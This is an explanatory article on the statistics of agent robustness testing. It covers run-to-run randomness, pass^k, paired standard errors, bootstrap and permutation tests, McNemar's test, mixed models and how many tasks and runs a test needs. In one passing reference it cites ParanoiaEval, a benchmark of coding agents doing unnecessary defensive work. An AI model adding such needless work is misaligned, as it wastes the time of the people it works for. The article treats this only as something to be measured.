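# Separating perturbation effects from run-to-run randomness in agent evaluations

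## What a robustness test compares and why identical runs differ

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a search engine, a database or a code interpreter, and acting on the results. A program around the model, which engineers call a harness or scaffold, relays the messages, executes the tool calls and ends the run. A robustness test measures how well an agent performs when its instructions, tools or surroundings change. Evaluators run the agent on a set of tasks as published, run it again on altered versions, and compare the two success rates. But the same agent can succeed on one run of an unaltered task and fail on another, so the two rates can differ even when the alteration has no effect.

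### The parts of the comparison

Suppose a traveller asks an airline's booking agent to move a reservation to the next morning at the lowest fare. The agent looks up the reservation, calls a flight-search tool, checks the fare rules and makes the change. In a benchmark this is one *task*, meaning a problem with a starting state (here a database of flights and reservations) and a rule for deciding success. The rule usually concerns the end state. In a similar example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a booking agent that says the flight is booked succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database. One complete attempt at the task is a *run*, and the full sequence of messages, tool calls and tool results in a run is its *trajectory*.

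In the *clean condition*, the agent gets the task as published. In the *perturbed condition*, the evaluator deliberately changes something but leaves the task solvable. For example, the flight-search tool might time out on the first call but work afterwards, so an agent that retries can still finish. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a benchmark for tool use, includes a similar perturbation in which the first tool call returns a timeout message. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests faults of this kind, as well as changes to the format of tool interfaces and paraphrases of the instructions.

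Each task has a *success probability* in each condition, which is the share of runs that would succeed if the task were repeated indefinitely. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) treats a single run as one toss of a coin weighted by that probability. The probability depends on the task, the agent and the grader (the procedure that scores the run). Evaluators can't observe it directly, so they have to estimate it from runs. Seven successes in ten runs suggest a probability near 0.7, but one success in a single run is consistent with almost any probability.

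*Pass@1* is the probability that a single attempt at a task succeeds, averaged over a benchmark's tasks. The *gap* is the clean success rate minus the perturbed success rate, in percentage points. Evaluators interpret a positive gap as fragility.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of customer-service tasks, introduced a stricter measure called *pass^k*, the probability that all k runs of a task succeed, averaged over tasks. If each run succeeds with probability 0.7, three runs all succeed with probability 0.7³, or about 0.34. For a task with c successes in n runs, the estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose k of the successes divided by the number of ways to choose k of the runs. Four successes in five runs give 6/10 for k = 2.

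Because pass^k raises each task's success probability to the power k before averaging, it also reflects how unevenly success is spread across tasks. Two tasks with probabilities 1.0 and 0.4 average 0.7 too, but their pass^3 is 0.53. In Yao and colleagues' retail tasks, an agent built on GPT-4o had a pass@1 of about 61% and a pass^8 of about 25%. If every task had the same success probability of 0.61, pass^8 would have been about 2%. The agent must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely, and this unevenness affects how far chance can move a gap.

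### Where randomness enters a run

A language model generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and drawing one of them. The *temperature* setting controls how random the draw is. The model computes each new token from the text so far, including its own earlier tokens and any tool results, so small differences grow. One run of the booking agent might start with a flight search and another with a question about baggage. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) compared repeated runs of coding agents token by token. The runs often diverged within the first few percent of tokens and went on to use different solution strategies.

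At temperature zero the model always picks the most probable token, which should make it deterministic, but the serving system (the hardware and software that run the model) still varies. Computers round the results of additions, so the order of adding affects the last digits. In double-precision arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the sixteenth decimal place. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the sums. If two tokens are almost tied, the last digits can determine which one the model picks. The programmer Simon Willison quotes an analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab that identifies varying server load, and hence batch size, as the main reason nearly all hosted models are nondeterministic.

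Tools and timing also add variation, and agents that operate a desktop from screenshots are an extreme case. *GUI-HARVEST* (2026) lists clocks, notifications, web content and rendering delays that differ even after a clean reset of the machine. It also shows two runs that match for four steps, diverge at the fifth and end with opposite scores. Slow responses can push a run past its time limit. In a post on evaluation infrastructure, Anthropic reports that pass rates seem to fluctuate with the time of day, probably because of traffic, though it has not quantified the effect. Runs can also interfere with each other. Anthropic's guide to evaluations warns that leftover files or a shortage of memory can make several runs fail together, in which case those runs are no longer independent.

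In customer-service benchmarks, a second language model often plays the customer. The database tools of *τ-bench* are deterministic and the customer's instructions are fixed, but the customer's wording varies between runs because that model samples its tokens too. The *τ-bench* grader adds no randomness because it compares the final database with the one correct outcome and checks the agent's replies for required facts. Other benchmarks use a language model as judge, which can pass a trajectory in one evaluation and fail the same trajectory in the next. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) examines the sources of variance by component and also includes ambiguous task descriptions and the framework's rules for retries and timeouts.

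Unlike the sources of variation above, the random placement of faults affects only the perturbed runs. Rabanser and colleagues inject faults with a fixed probability of 0.2, and the injector in *ReliabilityBench* (2026) draws a new random number at every tool call. If each call fails with probability 0.2, a run with three calls encounters no faults 51% of the time (0.8³), and a run with ten calls encounters none 11% of the time. Some runs in the perturbed condition are therefore effectively clean, while longer tasks receive more faults on average.

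The number of faults an agent encounters also depends on its behaviour. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) counted the faults that its injector delivered and found between zero and several dozen per case. Of the 55 cases with none, 29 had none because the agent never called a tool. Those 55 cases also had lower fault-free scores than the rest, so they cannot serve as a control group. Designers can avoid some of this variation by fixing the position of the fault, as *AgentRobustBench* does with the first call. They can also generate the fault schedule from seeds, the numbers that start a random-number generator. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) does this, using the same set of seeds for every method it compares.

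### Twenty-five tasks and a perturbation that does nothing

Suppose the booking agent succeeds with probability 0.7 on each of 25 tasks, and the timeout doesn't change this because the agent always retries and carries on as before. The evaluator runs each task once clean and once perturbed, and the runs are independent. Each pair of runs has four possible outcomes.

| Clean run | Perturbed run | Probability | Expected number of 25 tasks |
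|---|---|---|---|
| succeeds | succeeds | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | 12.25 |
| succeeds | fails | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 | 5.25 |
| fails | succeeds | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 | 5.25 |
| fails | fails | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 2.25 |

If the perturbation has no effect, about five of the 25 tasks will pass in the clean run and fail in the perturbed run, and about five will do the reverse. The gap in success rate averages zero over many repetitions of the test, but the two groups are rarely equal in any one test. Each task adds +1, 0 or −1 to the difference in successes, with a variance of 0.42, so the gap over 25 tasks has a standard deviation of √(0.42/25) = 0.13, or 13 percentage points. Roughly one test in five will show a drop of 12 points or more by chance, and about one in twelve will show a drop of 20 points or more.

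Some ways of reporting robustness make this harder to see. Rabanser and colleagues divide perturbed accuracy by clean accuracy and cap the result at 1. The cap removes chance gains under perturbation but keeps chance losses, which biases the average downward. In the 25-task example, the capped ratio would average about 0.93 even though the agent is perfectly robust. Their tests use five runs per task, which reduces this bias.

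A task can pass clean and fail perturbed by chance, so the tasks that did so, which evaluators like to examine, are not reliable evidence of where the perturbation did damage. The example has five of them, even though the perturbation had no effect. When the perturbation does have an effect, the scores still do not identify which failures it caused. Suppose it lowers the success probability from 0.7 to 0.5 by turning some successes into failures and never the reverse. The expected number of pass-then-fail pairs rises from 5.25 to 8.75 (25 × 0.7 × 0.5), and three in five of those pairs would have occurred anyway. Repeated runs in both conditions could show whether the perturbation affected a given task, because the effect is a change in the success probability and one run per condition barely constrains that change.

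*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a recent benchmark close in size to the example, tested ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. Each model ran each task once in the clean condition and once under each of twelve families of perturbation. The scaffold and grader were the same on both sides, and the paper concluded that "any difference within a pair is attributable to the single perturbed target." This is a fair description of the design, since nothing else differs on purpose, but it does not hold for the outcome of one pair. Each side is a single run at the provider's default temperature, so the outcomes can also differ by chance.

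Xu and colleagues then audited 30 cases, spread over 13 tasks, in which the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded on the clean run and failed on a perturbed one. All twelve perturbed runs of a task are compared with the same clean run, so one lucky clean success can produce several such cases. If a task with success probability 0.7 happens to pass clean, it yields 3.6 of them on average even when none of the twelve perturbations has any effect. The trajectories are better evidence of a perturbation effect than the pairs of outcomes. In 13 of the 30 failures, the agent accepted a corrupted value and carried it into its later reasoning and its answer, which ties the failure to the altered input. Some of the other failures involved faulty code or omitted requirements, which can also occur on a clean task, so an audit of clean failures would be the natural comparison.

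Task outcomes also flip in both directions between runs without any perturbation. *ReFold* (2026), a paper on managing the text that an agent carries from step to step, ran several configurations twice on the same 50 tasks. In one configuration, five tasks passed only in the first run and two passed only in the second. In another, three passed only in the first run and five only in the second. In *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026), the baseline went from 88 successes to 91 in a rerun of 100 tasks at temperature zero, with six tasks changing from success to failure and nine from failure to success.

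The example exaggerates how often results flip by chance, because tasks seldom all have a success probability of 0.7, and a task that the agent always or never solves cannot flip by chance. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) ran a small coding agent eight times on 128 tasks; 83 were never solved, 10 were solved every time, and only 35 had mixed results. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 desktop tasks, of which 42 earned full credit every time and six never did. If the 25-task example instead had ten tasks at 1, five at 0 and ten at 0.75, the average would still be 0.7, but the expected number of flips would fall to about two in each direction, and the standard deviation of the gap to about 8 points. The size of the gap that chance can explain therefore depends on the spread of success probabilities as well as their average, and one run per task does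 not reveal that spread.

### These tasks, or tasks like them

An evaluator who sees a gap may want to know whether it would remain if every task in the benchmark were repeated indefinitely in both conditions. Or the evaluator may want to know whether it holds for the wider class of tasks that the benchmark represents, such as everything travellers might ask of the booking agent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *New Report*, from February 2026, draws the same distinction for accuracy scores. It separates "benchmark accuracy", performance on the questions in a benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", performance across the broader set of similar questions.

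Running each task more times reduces the uncertainty from run noise, the chance variation between repeated runs, but not the uncertainty from which tasks were sampled. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 runs of each of 20 tasks, whose success probabilities could fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Run noise made the average success rate on those 20 tasks uncertain by about 2 percentage points. As an estimate for the whole population of tasks, the same average was uncertain by about 7 points, because another 20 tasks would have had other success probabilities. More runs of the same tasks could shrink the 2 points toward zero but would leave most of the 7-point uncertainty.

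The gap measured on a benchmark applies to a wider class of tasks only if the perturbation hurts those tasks as much on average. Suppose the timeout lowers the booking agent's score by 30 points on trips with a connection, which take several searches, and has no effect on direct flights. If ten of the 25 benchmark tasks involve a connection, the gap on the benchmark is 12 points. If only one in five real requests involves a connection, the gap for the wider class is 6 points. Repeating the benchmark would make the 12-point estimate more precise but would not reveal that the gap for the wider class is 6. As Milletarì and Kundu note, extra attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks, and the usual formulas for the wider class assume that the tasks are independent draws from it.

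Benchmarks often break that assumption for practical reasons. Toolathlon, one of the two task sources in *AgentPerturb*, has 79 tasks, but Xu and colleagues report only on the 25 that finished the clean run and all twelve perturbed runs within their computing budget. Clean and perturbed results still come from the same tasks, so the selection doesn't bias a claim about those 25. But tasks that finish within the budget may well be shorter or easier than the rest, so the gap on all 79 could be larger or smaller.

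## The uncertainty of a clean-versus-perturbed gap

Every measured gap has a standard error, the typical distance between the measured value and the true one, which an evaluator can estimate from the same runs that produced the gap. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) brought most of the method from older experimental sciences to language models. The paper compares two models on the same questions, but the same algebra applies to one agent attempting the same tasks in two conditions. It recommends reporting a standard error with every score, analysing differences question by question, averaging several sampled answers per question, adjusting for questions that come in related groups, and checking in advance whether the evaluation is large enough to detect the difference of interest.

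### From one task to the whole benchmark

Take n tasks. Task i has success probability p_i in the clean condition and q_i in the perturbed condition. The evaluator runs it K_c times clean and K_p times perturbed, and subtracts the perturbed share of successes from the clean share. If the evaluator did this over and over for the same task, the results would centre on p_i − q_i. A single pass/fail run has variance p_i(1 − p_i), averaging K_c independent runs divides that by K_c, and the variances of two independent quantities add up when one is subtracted from the other. So run noise gives the difference for task i a variance of

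p_i(1 − p_i)/K_c + q_i(1 − q_i)/K_p.

The true effect p_i − q_i also varies from task to task, as it did for trips with and without a connection. For a task drawn at random from the wider class, the total variance of the measured difference is the variance of the true effects plus the average of the run-noise variance. (Statisticians know this as the law of total variance.) The gap is the mean of n such differences, and if the tasks are independent draws, taking the mean divides the variance by n:

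Var(gap) = (1/n) × [Var(p_i − q_i) + mean of p_i(1 − p_i)/K_c + mean of q_i(1 − q_i)/K_p]

The standard error is the square root of this variance. In the earlier example, all 25 tasks had a success probability of 0.7 in both conditions, so Var(p_i − q_i) was zero and each run-noise term was 0.21. These values give the variance of 0.42/25 used there.

Pairing by task changes the standard error of the gap but not the gap itself, because the mean of the per-task differences equals the difference of the means. The variance of those differences is Var(p_i − q_i) = Var(p_i) + Var(q_i) − 2Cov(p_i, q_i). An evaluator who computes a separate standard error for each success rate and then combines the two leaves out the covariance, and so counts the spread of task difficulty twice, once per condition. Pairing removes that shared difficulty. If the clean and perturbed runs used different tasks, the covariance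 would be zero and the larger, unpaired standard error would be correct.

Running each task more times shrinks the two run-noise terms but does not change Var(p_i − q_i). Adding tasks reduces the contribution of all three terms to the gap's variance. If the evaluator cares only about the tasks in the benchmark, Var(p_i − q_i) drops out, because those tasks are the whole population rather than a sample.

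The formula assumes that runs are independent. Sharing random draws between the conditions would subtract a further covariance term from the variance. Scheduling can also make runs dependent. If someone does all the clean runs on Monday and all the perturbed runs on Tuesday, a difference in server load becomes part of the gap, and no term in the formula accounts for it. Alternating between the conditions is an easy precaution.

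### A 6-point gap under four designs

Suppose an agent succeeds on 70% of clean runs and 64% of perturbed runs over 100 tasks. The average within-task variance is 0.11 in each condition, and the true effects have a variance of 0.01 across tasks, which is a standard deviation of 10 points around the 6-point average. A clean run of a randomly chosen task has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, of which 0.11 is run noise and 0.10 is variation in difficulty. A perturbed run has a variance of about 0.23, of which 0.11 is run noise and 0.12 is variation in difficulty.

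The table gives the standard error with and without pairing, for one run and for five runs of each task in each condition. The last column is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, a range that should contain the true gap in 95% of repetitions of the whole test.

| Design | Variance of the gap | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | (0.10 + 0.12 + 0.11 + 0.11)/100 | 6.6 | −7 to 19 |
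| Unpaired, five runs | (0.10 + 0.12 + 0.022 + 0.022)/100 | 5.1 | −4 to 16 |
| Paired, one run | (0.01 + 0.11 + 0.11)/100 | 4.8 | −3 to 15 |
| Paired, five runs | (0.01 + 0.022 + 0.022)/100 | 2.3 | 1 to 11 |

The gap is 6 points in every row, but only the paired analysis with five runs distinguishes it from zero. In that analysis, the gap is 2.6 standard errors from zero, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 1% of the time. With paired single runs, the gap is 1.25 standard errors from zero, and chance would produce one at least that large about 21% of the time.

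Repeating runs helps little here unless the analysis is paired. With unlimited runs, the standard error would still be 4.7 points without pairing, compared with 1 point with it. For a claim about these 100 tasks alone, the paired standard errors are slightly lower, at 4.7 points with single runs and 2.1 with five.

The assumed benefit of pairing is consistent with real data. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that an unpaired test needed a median of 2.15 times as many items as a paired one (range 1.33 to 5.39). The corresponding factor in the worked example is 0.44/0.23, or 1.9. *UserSWE* (2026), which ran eleven coding agents on the same 72 tasks, found that differences in task difficulty were the larger of its two sources of variation, and paired every comparison to remove them.

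### Run noise is usually the larger part

Whether repeated runs are worthwhile depends on how large the run-noise terms are relative to Var(p_i − q_i). *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured both across more than 100,000 pairs of language models. It splits total noise into prediction noise, its term for run noise, and data noise, the task-sampling noise that comes from which questions the benchmark happens to contain. In paired comparisons, prediction noise was typically larger than data noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was usually less than half of that from prediction noise.

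Wang's example for HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 Python programming problems, takes a typical pair of models with an accuracy near 50%. The right-hand column gives the smallest difference with a p-value below 0.05. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two sides were equally good.)

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
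|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6% | 11% |
| Unpaired, answers averaged | 4% | 8% |
| Paired | 4% | 8% |
| Paired, answers averaged | 1–2% | 2–4% |

As in the worked example, pairing and averaging each help a little on their own and a great deal together.

Wang's closest comparison to a robustness test is between two training runs that started from the same checkpoint (a saved state of the model), scored on the 500 software-repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Data noise was about a sixth of prediction noise. With one answer per task and a paired analysis, the two versions differed by 1.7 standard errors; averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised that to 3.5. Two versions of one model largely find the same tasks hard, and one agent's results in two conditions should match at least as closely. But a perturbation can affect tasks more unevenly than a little extra training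 does, which increases Var(p_i − q_i). Wang measured no perturbations, so it remains an open question how far the finding applies to faults in particular tools.

The paper gives a rule of thumb for reading other people's results. With one run per task, the standard error of a paired difference is roughly that of a single score, √(p(1 − p)/n). In the worked example, the rule gives 4.6 points, and the exact value is 4.8. The rule works because success probabilities in most benchmarks cluster near 0 and 1, following a Beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, for which the average within-task variance is exactly half of p(1 − p). This variance is 0.105 at 70% success and 0.115 at 64%, so the 0.11 assumed above is typical. For 25 tasks at 70%, the rule gives a standard error of about 9 points.

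For a task with c successes in K runs, the estimated within-task variance is (c/K)(1 − c/K) × K/(K − 1), which requires at least two runs. Measured differences between conditions include run noise as well as true effects, so the variance of the true effects is the variance of the measured differences minus the run noise left after averaging. In the worked example with five runs, the measured differences have a standard deviation of 23 points (variance 0.054). Run noise accounts for 0.044 of that variance, so the true effects have a standard deviation of only 10 points. Without the subtraction, an evaluator would report that the perturbation sharply lowers performance on some tasks and improves it on others, when much of that variation is chance. Wang tested the correction on MATH500 with five answers per question and found that estimates without it were off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled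 questions.

A common way to get an error bar, running the whole benchmark five times and taking the standard deviation of the five overall scores, wastes most of the data. In a simulation with 100 tasks and five runs, Wang's estimate of run noise from overall scores had about 500 times the variance of an estimate from task-level outcomes. This method also leaves out task-sampling noise. Wang considers that wrong for almost any benchmark, because people care about the ability behind the score and not about the particular questions. Task-sampling noise can be left out when the claim is only about the benchmark's own tasks.

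### Repeated runs are not extra tasks

Five runs of 100 tasks give 500 outcomes per condition but cover only 100 tasks. Miller warns against computing a standard error across all the answers as if each came from a new question. Milletarì and Kundu's framework has three levels: scenarios (a set of tools and a starting state), tasks within a scenario, and runs within a task. At each level, the variance of an average combines variance from the level below with variance from differences between the units at that level. In their simulation of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, described earlier, the correct standard error for the wider class of tasks was about 7 points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 independent tasks gave 2.5 points, which is 2.9 times too small, and this pooled estimate keeps shrinking as more runs of the same tasks are added.

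Treating repeated runs of a task as independent understates the uncertainty of a gap more when the perturbation's effect varies more across tasks. Write V for Var(p_i − q_i), W for the sum of the two within-task variances, and K for the number of runs per condition. If an evaluator pairs each clean run with a perturbed run of the same task and treats the nK pairs as independent, the true variance is (KV + W)/(V + W) times the reported variance. In the worked example with five runs, this ratio is only 1.17, so the pooled standard error is 2.1 points instead of 2.3. Pairing removes the differences in task difficulty that cause most of the understatement for a single success rate. But if the effects had a standard deviation of 20 points and each task had 20 runs per condition, the pooled standard error would be half the correct value.

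Tasks can come in groups too, for example when several share a database or a code repository. A clustered standard error accounts for this. It is calculated by adding up the deviations from the average gap within each group, squaring the group totals, summing the squares, taking the square root and dividing by n. Miller compared clustered standard errors with naive ones and found that the clustered error was 3.05 times larger for DROP, which has many questions about each passage, and 1.88 times larger for MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics problems in several languages.

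The same reasoning applies to claims about single tasks. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after fine-tuning and counted the tasks whose individual 95% intervals for the change excluded zero. Ten of the 98 tasks in a retail scenario met this criterion. If fine-tuning had changed nothing, chance could have produced about five, so those ten would be a poor guide to which tasks had changed. In a banking scenario, 46 of 104 tasks met it, far more than chance would explain.

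### Paired standard errors and the bootstrap

With a few hundred tasks or more, an evaluator needs only the paired standard error. To compute it, the evaluator averages each task's runs in each condition, subtracts one average from the other, and divides the standard deviation of the n task differences by √n. This works for both pass/fail and partial-credit scores. It also works for any number of runs per task, because the spread of the differences already includes the run noise that remains after averaging.

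The bootstrap estimates the same uncertainty by simulation. It draws n tasks at random with replacement, keeps all the clean and perturbed runs of each drawn task together, recomputes the gap, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the recomputed gaps is the interval. *ParanoiaEval* (2026), which measures unnecessary defensive work by coding agents, used 10,000 resamples of 200 task pairs, each with three runs per condition. Indeed's *bootstrap confidence intervals for llm evaluation* (2026) compared five bootstrap schemes in simulations of repeated outputs and also recommends resampling the inputs. Redrawing the runs within each task as well would count run noise twice, which would inflate the standard error in the worked example from 2.3 to 3.0 points.

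For a plain gap, Wang shows algebraically that the two methods are nearly equivalent, and Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary. The bootstrap becomes useful for measures that are not simple averages, such as the ratio of perturbed to clean accuracy. For these, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a paired bootstrap or permutation test. A gap in pass^k is still an average over tasks, so the paired standard error applies to the per-task estimates. Milletarì and Kundu derive an exact formula for the run noise in those estimates.

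### The objection from small benchmarks

Both methods need many tasks. The paired standard error relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent values is approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that benchmarks with tens or hundreds of questions are often too small for this approximation. They simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions and counted how often each method's intervals contained the true value. For a single success rate on 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals from the CLT contained the true value 92.5% of the time. This rate was lower on smaller benchmarks, and the bootstrap did not fix the problem. In paired comparisons on small benchmarks, intervals from all the non-Bayesian methods contained the true value much less often than their nominal rate.

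If none of 20 tasks changes its outcome under a perturbation, every difference is zero, so the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. Yet a perturbation that breaks one task in ten would leave all 20 unchanged about 12% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues propose Bayesian intervals instead. For paired data, their method starts with a prior, a distribution of plausible values before any data are seen. This prior treats all success rates as equally likely in each condition and favors a positive correlation between the two conditions. The method draws 10,000 combinations of these values, weights each by how well it predicts the observed pairs of outcomes, and reports the middle 95% of the weighted differences in success rate. For a single success rate, they find that the Wilson interval, an older formula that stays between 0 and 1, also performs well.

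They accept the CLT for benchmarks with thousands of questions but decline to name a threshold because, they argue, their alternatives perform no worse on large samples. However, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports that the paired method got worse beyond about 125 items in simulations. A likely reason is that fewer of the 10,000 prior draws fit as the data grow, so the result depends on only a few of them. Arawjo agrees with them about the bootstrap, warning against it below 100 items. The paired Bayesian interval is therefore a good choice for a robustness test with 25 or 50 tasks and single runs, but a doubtful one for a test with several hundred tasks.

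### McNemar's test and label permutation

Whether a gap differs from zero is a narrower question than how large it is, and two tests can address it without a normal approximation. McNemar's test applies when each task has one clean run and one perturbed run. It ignores tasks with the same outcome in both conditions and counts those that passed only clean (b) and those that passed only perturbed (c). If the perturbation leaves the average success rate unchanged, a task whose outcome differs is equally likely to count toward b or c, so b behaves like the number of heads in b + c fair coin tosses.

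In the worked example with single runs, we expect about 15 tasks lost and 9 gained. If each change were a fair coin toss, a split at least that uneven would have a probability of 31%. Six tasks lost and none gained would also be a 6-point gap, but the probability would be 3%. The number of changes in the opposite direction therefore matters as much as the gap, and readers cannot work it out from the two success rates alone. With five or fewer changed tasks, the result cannot reach the usual 5% significance level even if every change is in the same direction.

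*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) applied an exact version of the test to a problem much like robustness, checking whether a cheaper way of running a model had made it worse. For one compressed version of Llama-3.1 8B, accuracy fell by 0.79 points across several datasets, and the test gave a p-value of about 0.00002. This version of the test is one-sided, so it counts only losses as evidence. That roughly halves the p-value and is fair if the evaluator chooses it before seeing the results.

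McNemar's test needs a single verdict per task in each condition, so repeated runs have to be combined. *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (2026) used the majority of three runs. The verdicts differed between conditions on six of 43 tasks, and all six favoured the same condition (p = 0.031). But using the majority changes the quantity being tested. With many runs, a fall in success probability from 0.9 to 0.6 would leave the verdict unchanged, while a fall from 0.55 to 0.45 would change it from success to failure.

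Label permutation keeps all the runs. If the perturbation has no effect, the labels "clean" and "perturbed" are arbitrary, so the evaluator can swap them at random within tasks, recompute the gap many times, and count how often it is at least as large as the observed gap. The demonstrations paper also did this with its individual runs and got a p-value of 0.034. *ParanoiaEval* instead swaps all three clean runs of a task with all three perturbed runs. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a test of memory in software agents, likewise swaps all three runs of a task as a block.

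The choice between these two kinds of swap matters when the perturbation helps some tasks and hurts others. Shuffling individual runs tests whether any task's success probability changed, and the shuffled gaps reflect little besides run noise. Their standard deviation is about 2.1 points in the worked example with five runs, which is suitable for a claim about the benchmark's own tasks. Swapping whole sets of runs preserves the uneven effects and gives a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, which is suitable for a claim about the wider class of tasks. Individual shuffling produces too many false alarms when used for the wider claim.

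Related tasks must also swap together. *FDE-Bench* (2026) groups its tasks into 14 families and flips each family as a unit, which gives 2^14, or 16,384, possible assignments. Having fewer families limits how small the p-value can be. With five families there are 32 assignments, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06.

### Mixed-effects logistic models

A mixed-effects logistic model can handle designs that are too irregular for task-by-task subtraction, such as those where crashes leave unequal numbers of runs or where several agents are crossed with several perturbations. It models the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)). Each task has its own baseline, and the perturbation shifts the log-odds by an average amount plus a task-specific deviation. The model treats the baselines and deviations as draws from normal distributions and estimates their spread. Leaving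 out the deviations assumes that the perturbation shifts every task's log-odds equally, which makes the standard error too small for generalizing to the wider class of tasks, much as pooling runs does.

The estimated shift is in log-odds, so its size in percentage points depends on the task's success rate in the clean condition. A fall of 0.5 in log-odds takes a task from 50% to 38%, or from 95% to 92%. To recover a gap in percentage points, the analyst has to average the predicted probabilities over tasks in each condition and take the difference. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) made this conversion by simulation. It also had a fallback for a common problem, in which some combination of conditions contains only successes or only failures and the ordinary estimate diverges to infinity.

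These models also need enough data at each level. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fitted one to a large collection of agent results, but could not estimate run-to-run variation separately because there was generally only one run per combination of task, model and scaffold. *WorkWorlds* (2026) had only eight tasks, too few to estimate the spread between tasks, and used generalised estimating equations instead. These estimate the average difference directly and allow for correlation within each task, but their usual standard errors also tend to be too small with so few groups. The study therefore repeated the analysis with each task left out in turn. Hierarchical Bayesian models, such as those in the HiBayES framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), can stabilise the estimates by adding priors for the spreads, but with eight tasks the results will depend noticeably on those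 priors.

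## How many tasks and runs a robustness test needs

The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size when one exists. In the example of a 6-point gap over 100 tasks, the paired test with single runs has a power of 24%, so it would miss the gap about three times in four. Five runs of each task per condition raise the power to 73%. An evaluator who has rough values for the variances can calculate these figures before running anything.

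Most planners aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level. A measured gap must be 1.96 standard errors to be significant, and the true gap must be 0.84 standard errors larger than that for four in five measured gaps to pass the threshold. A design's smallest detectable gap is therefore 2.80 times its standard error. In the example, this is 13.4 points with single runs and 6.5 points with five runs.

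Low power also exaggerates the gaps that reach significance. In the example, a gap measured with single runs has to exceed 9.4 points to be significant, so every significant drop overstates the true 6-point drop by more than half.

### Run counts on a fixed benchmark

For a claim about the benchmark's own tasks, only run noise matters. Write σ for the standard deviation of the overall score from one run of the whole benchmark to the next. With K runs per condition, the gap has a standard error of σ√(2/K). Setting the gap Δ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for K gives

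K = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/Δ²

Bjarnason and colleagues applied this formula to the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using the lowest, median and highest values of σ from their repeated runs (0.7, 1.5 and 1.8 points). The last column below extends the calculation to a 50-task benchmark with the same average noise per task as the median case.

| Gap to detect | 500 tasks, σ = 0.7 | 500 tasks, σ = 1.5 | 500 tasks, σ = 1.8 | 50 tasks, σ = 4.7 |
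|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 | 354 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 | 89 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of runs needed. Stricter standards add fewer runs. For a 2-point gap at σ = 1.5, raising power to 95% increases the number from nine to 15, and tightening the significance level to 0.001 instead increases it to 20. The entries of 1 and 2 need care because the formula treats σ as known. A single run per condition is enough only if someone has already measured σ for a similar agent on the same tasks.

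The 50-task column follows from how run noise averages out across tasks. The variance of the overall score is the average within-task variance divided by the number of tasks. A σ of 1.5 points on 500 tasks implies a within-task variance of about 0.11, and the same noise per task gives a σ of 4.7 points on 50 tasks. Detecting a 2-point gap takes nine runs of 500 tasks or 89 runs of 50 tasks, which is about 4,500 single-task runs per condition either way. For a fixed benchmark, the detectable gap therefore depends on the number of tasks times the number of runs. At this noise level, that product must be about 4,400 for a 2-point gap, 710 for a 5-point gap and 180 for a 10-point gap. With 25 tasks and one run of each, an evaluator can detect only a gap of 27 points or more.

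*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) measured coding agents repeatedly on a single task and estimated that detecting an upgrade of the underlying model would take about 21 runs of each version. Telling apart agents that used the same model would take 39 to 113 runs of each. A few runs were enough to reveal large operational faults, such as a prompt cache that failed for one combination of agent and model.

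Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) used a two-stage power analysis to choose the number of runs for *ReasonBENCH*, a study of how much reasoning systems' scores vary from run to run on six sets of 50 to 109 problems. First, they calculated that a test would detect a 5-point difference with 90% power only if σ was at most 2.1 points, a threshold that corresponds to about five runs per configuration. Then they assumed that the real σ was 4 points and calculated that nine runs would be enough to show that it exceeded 2.1. They ran 30.

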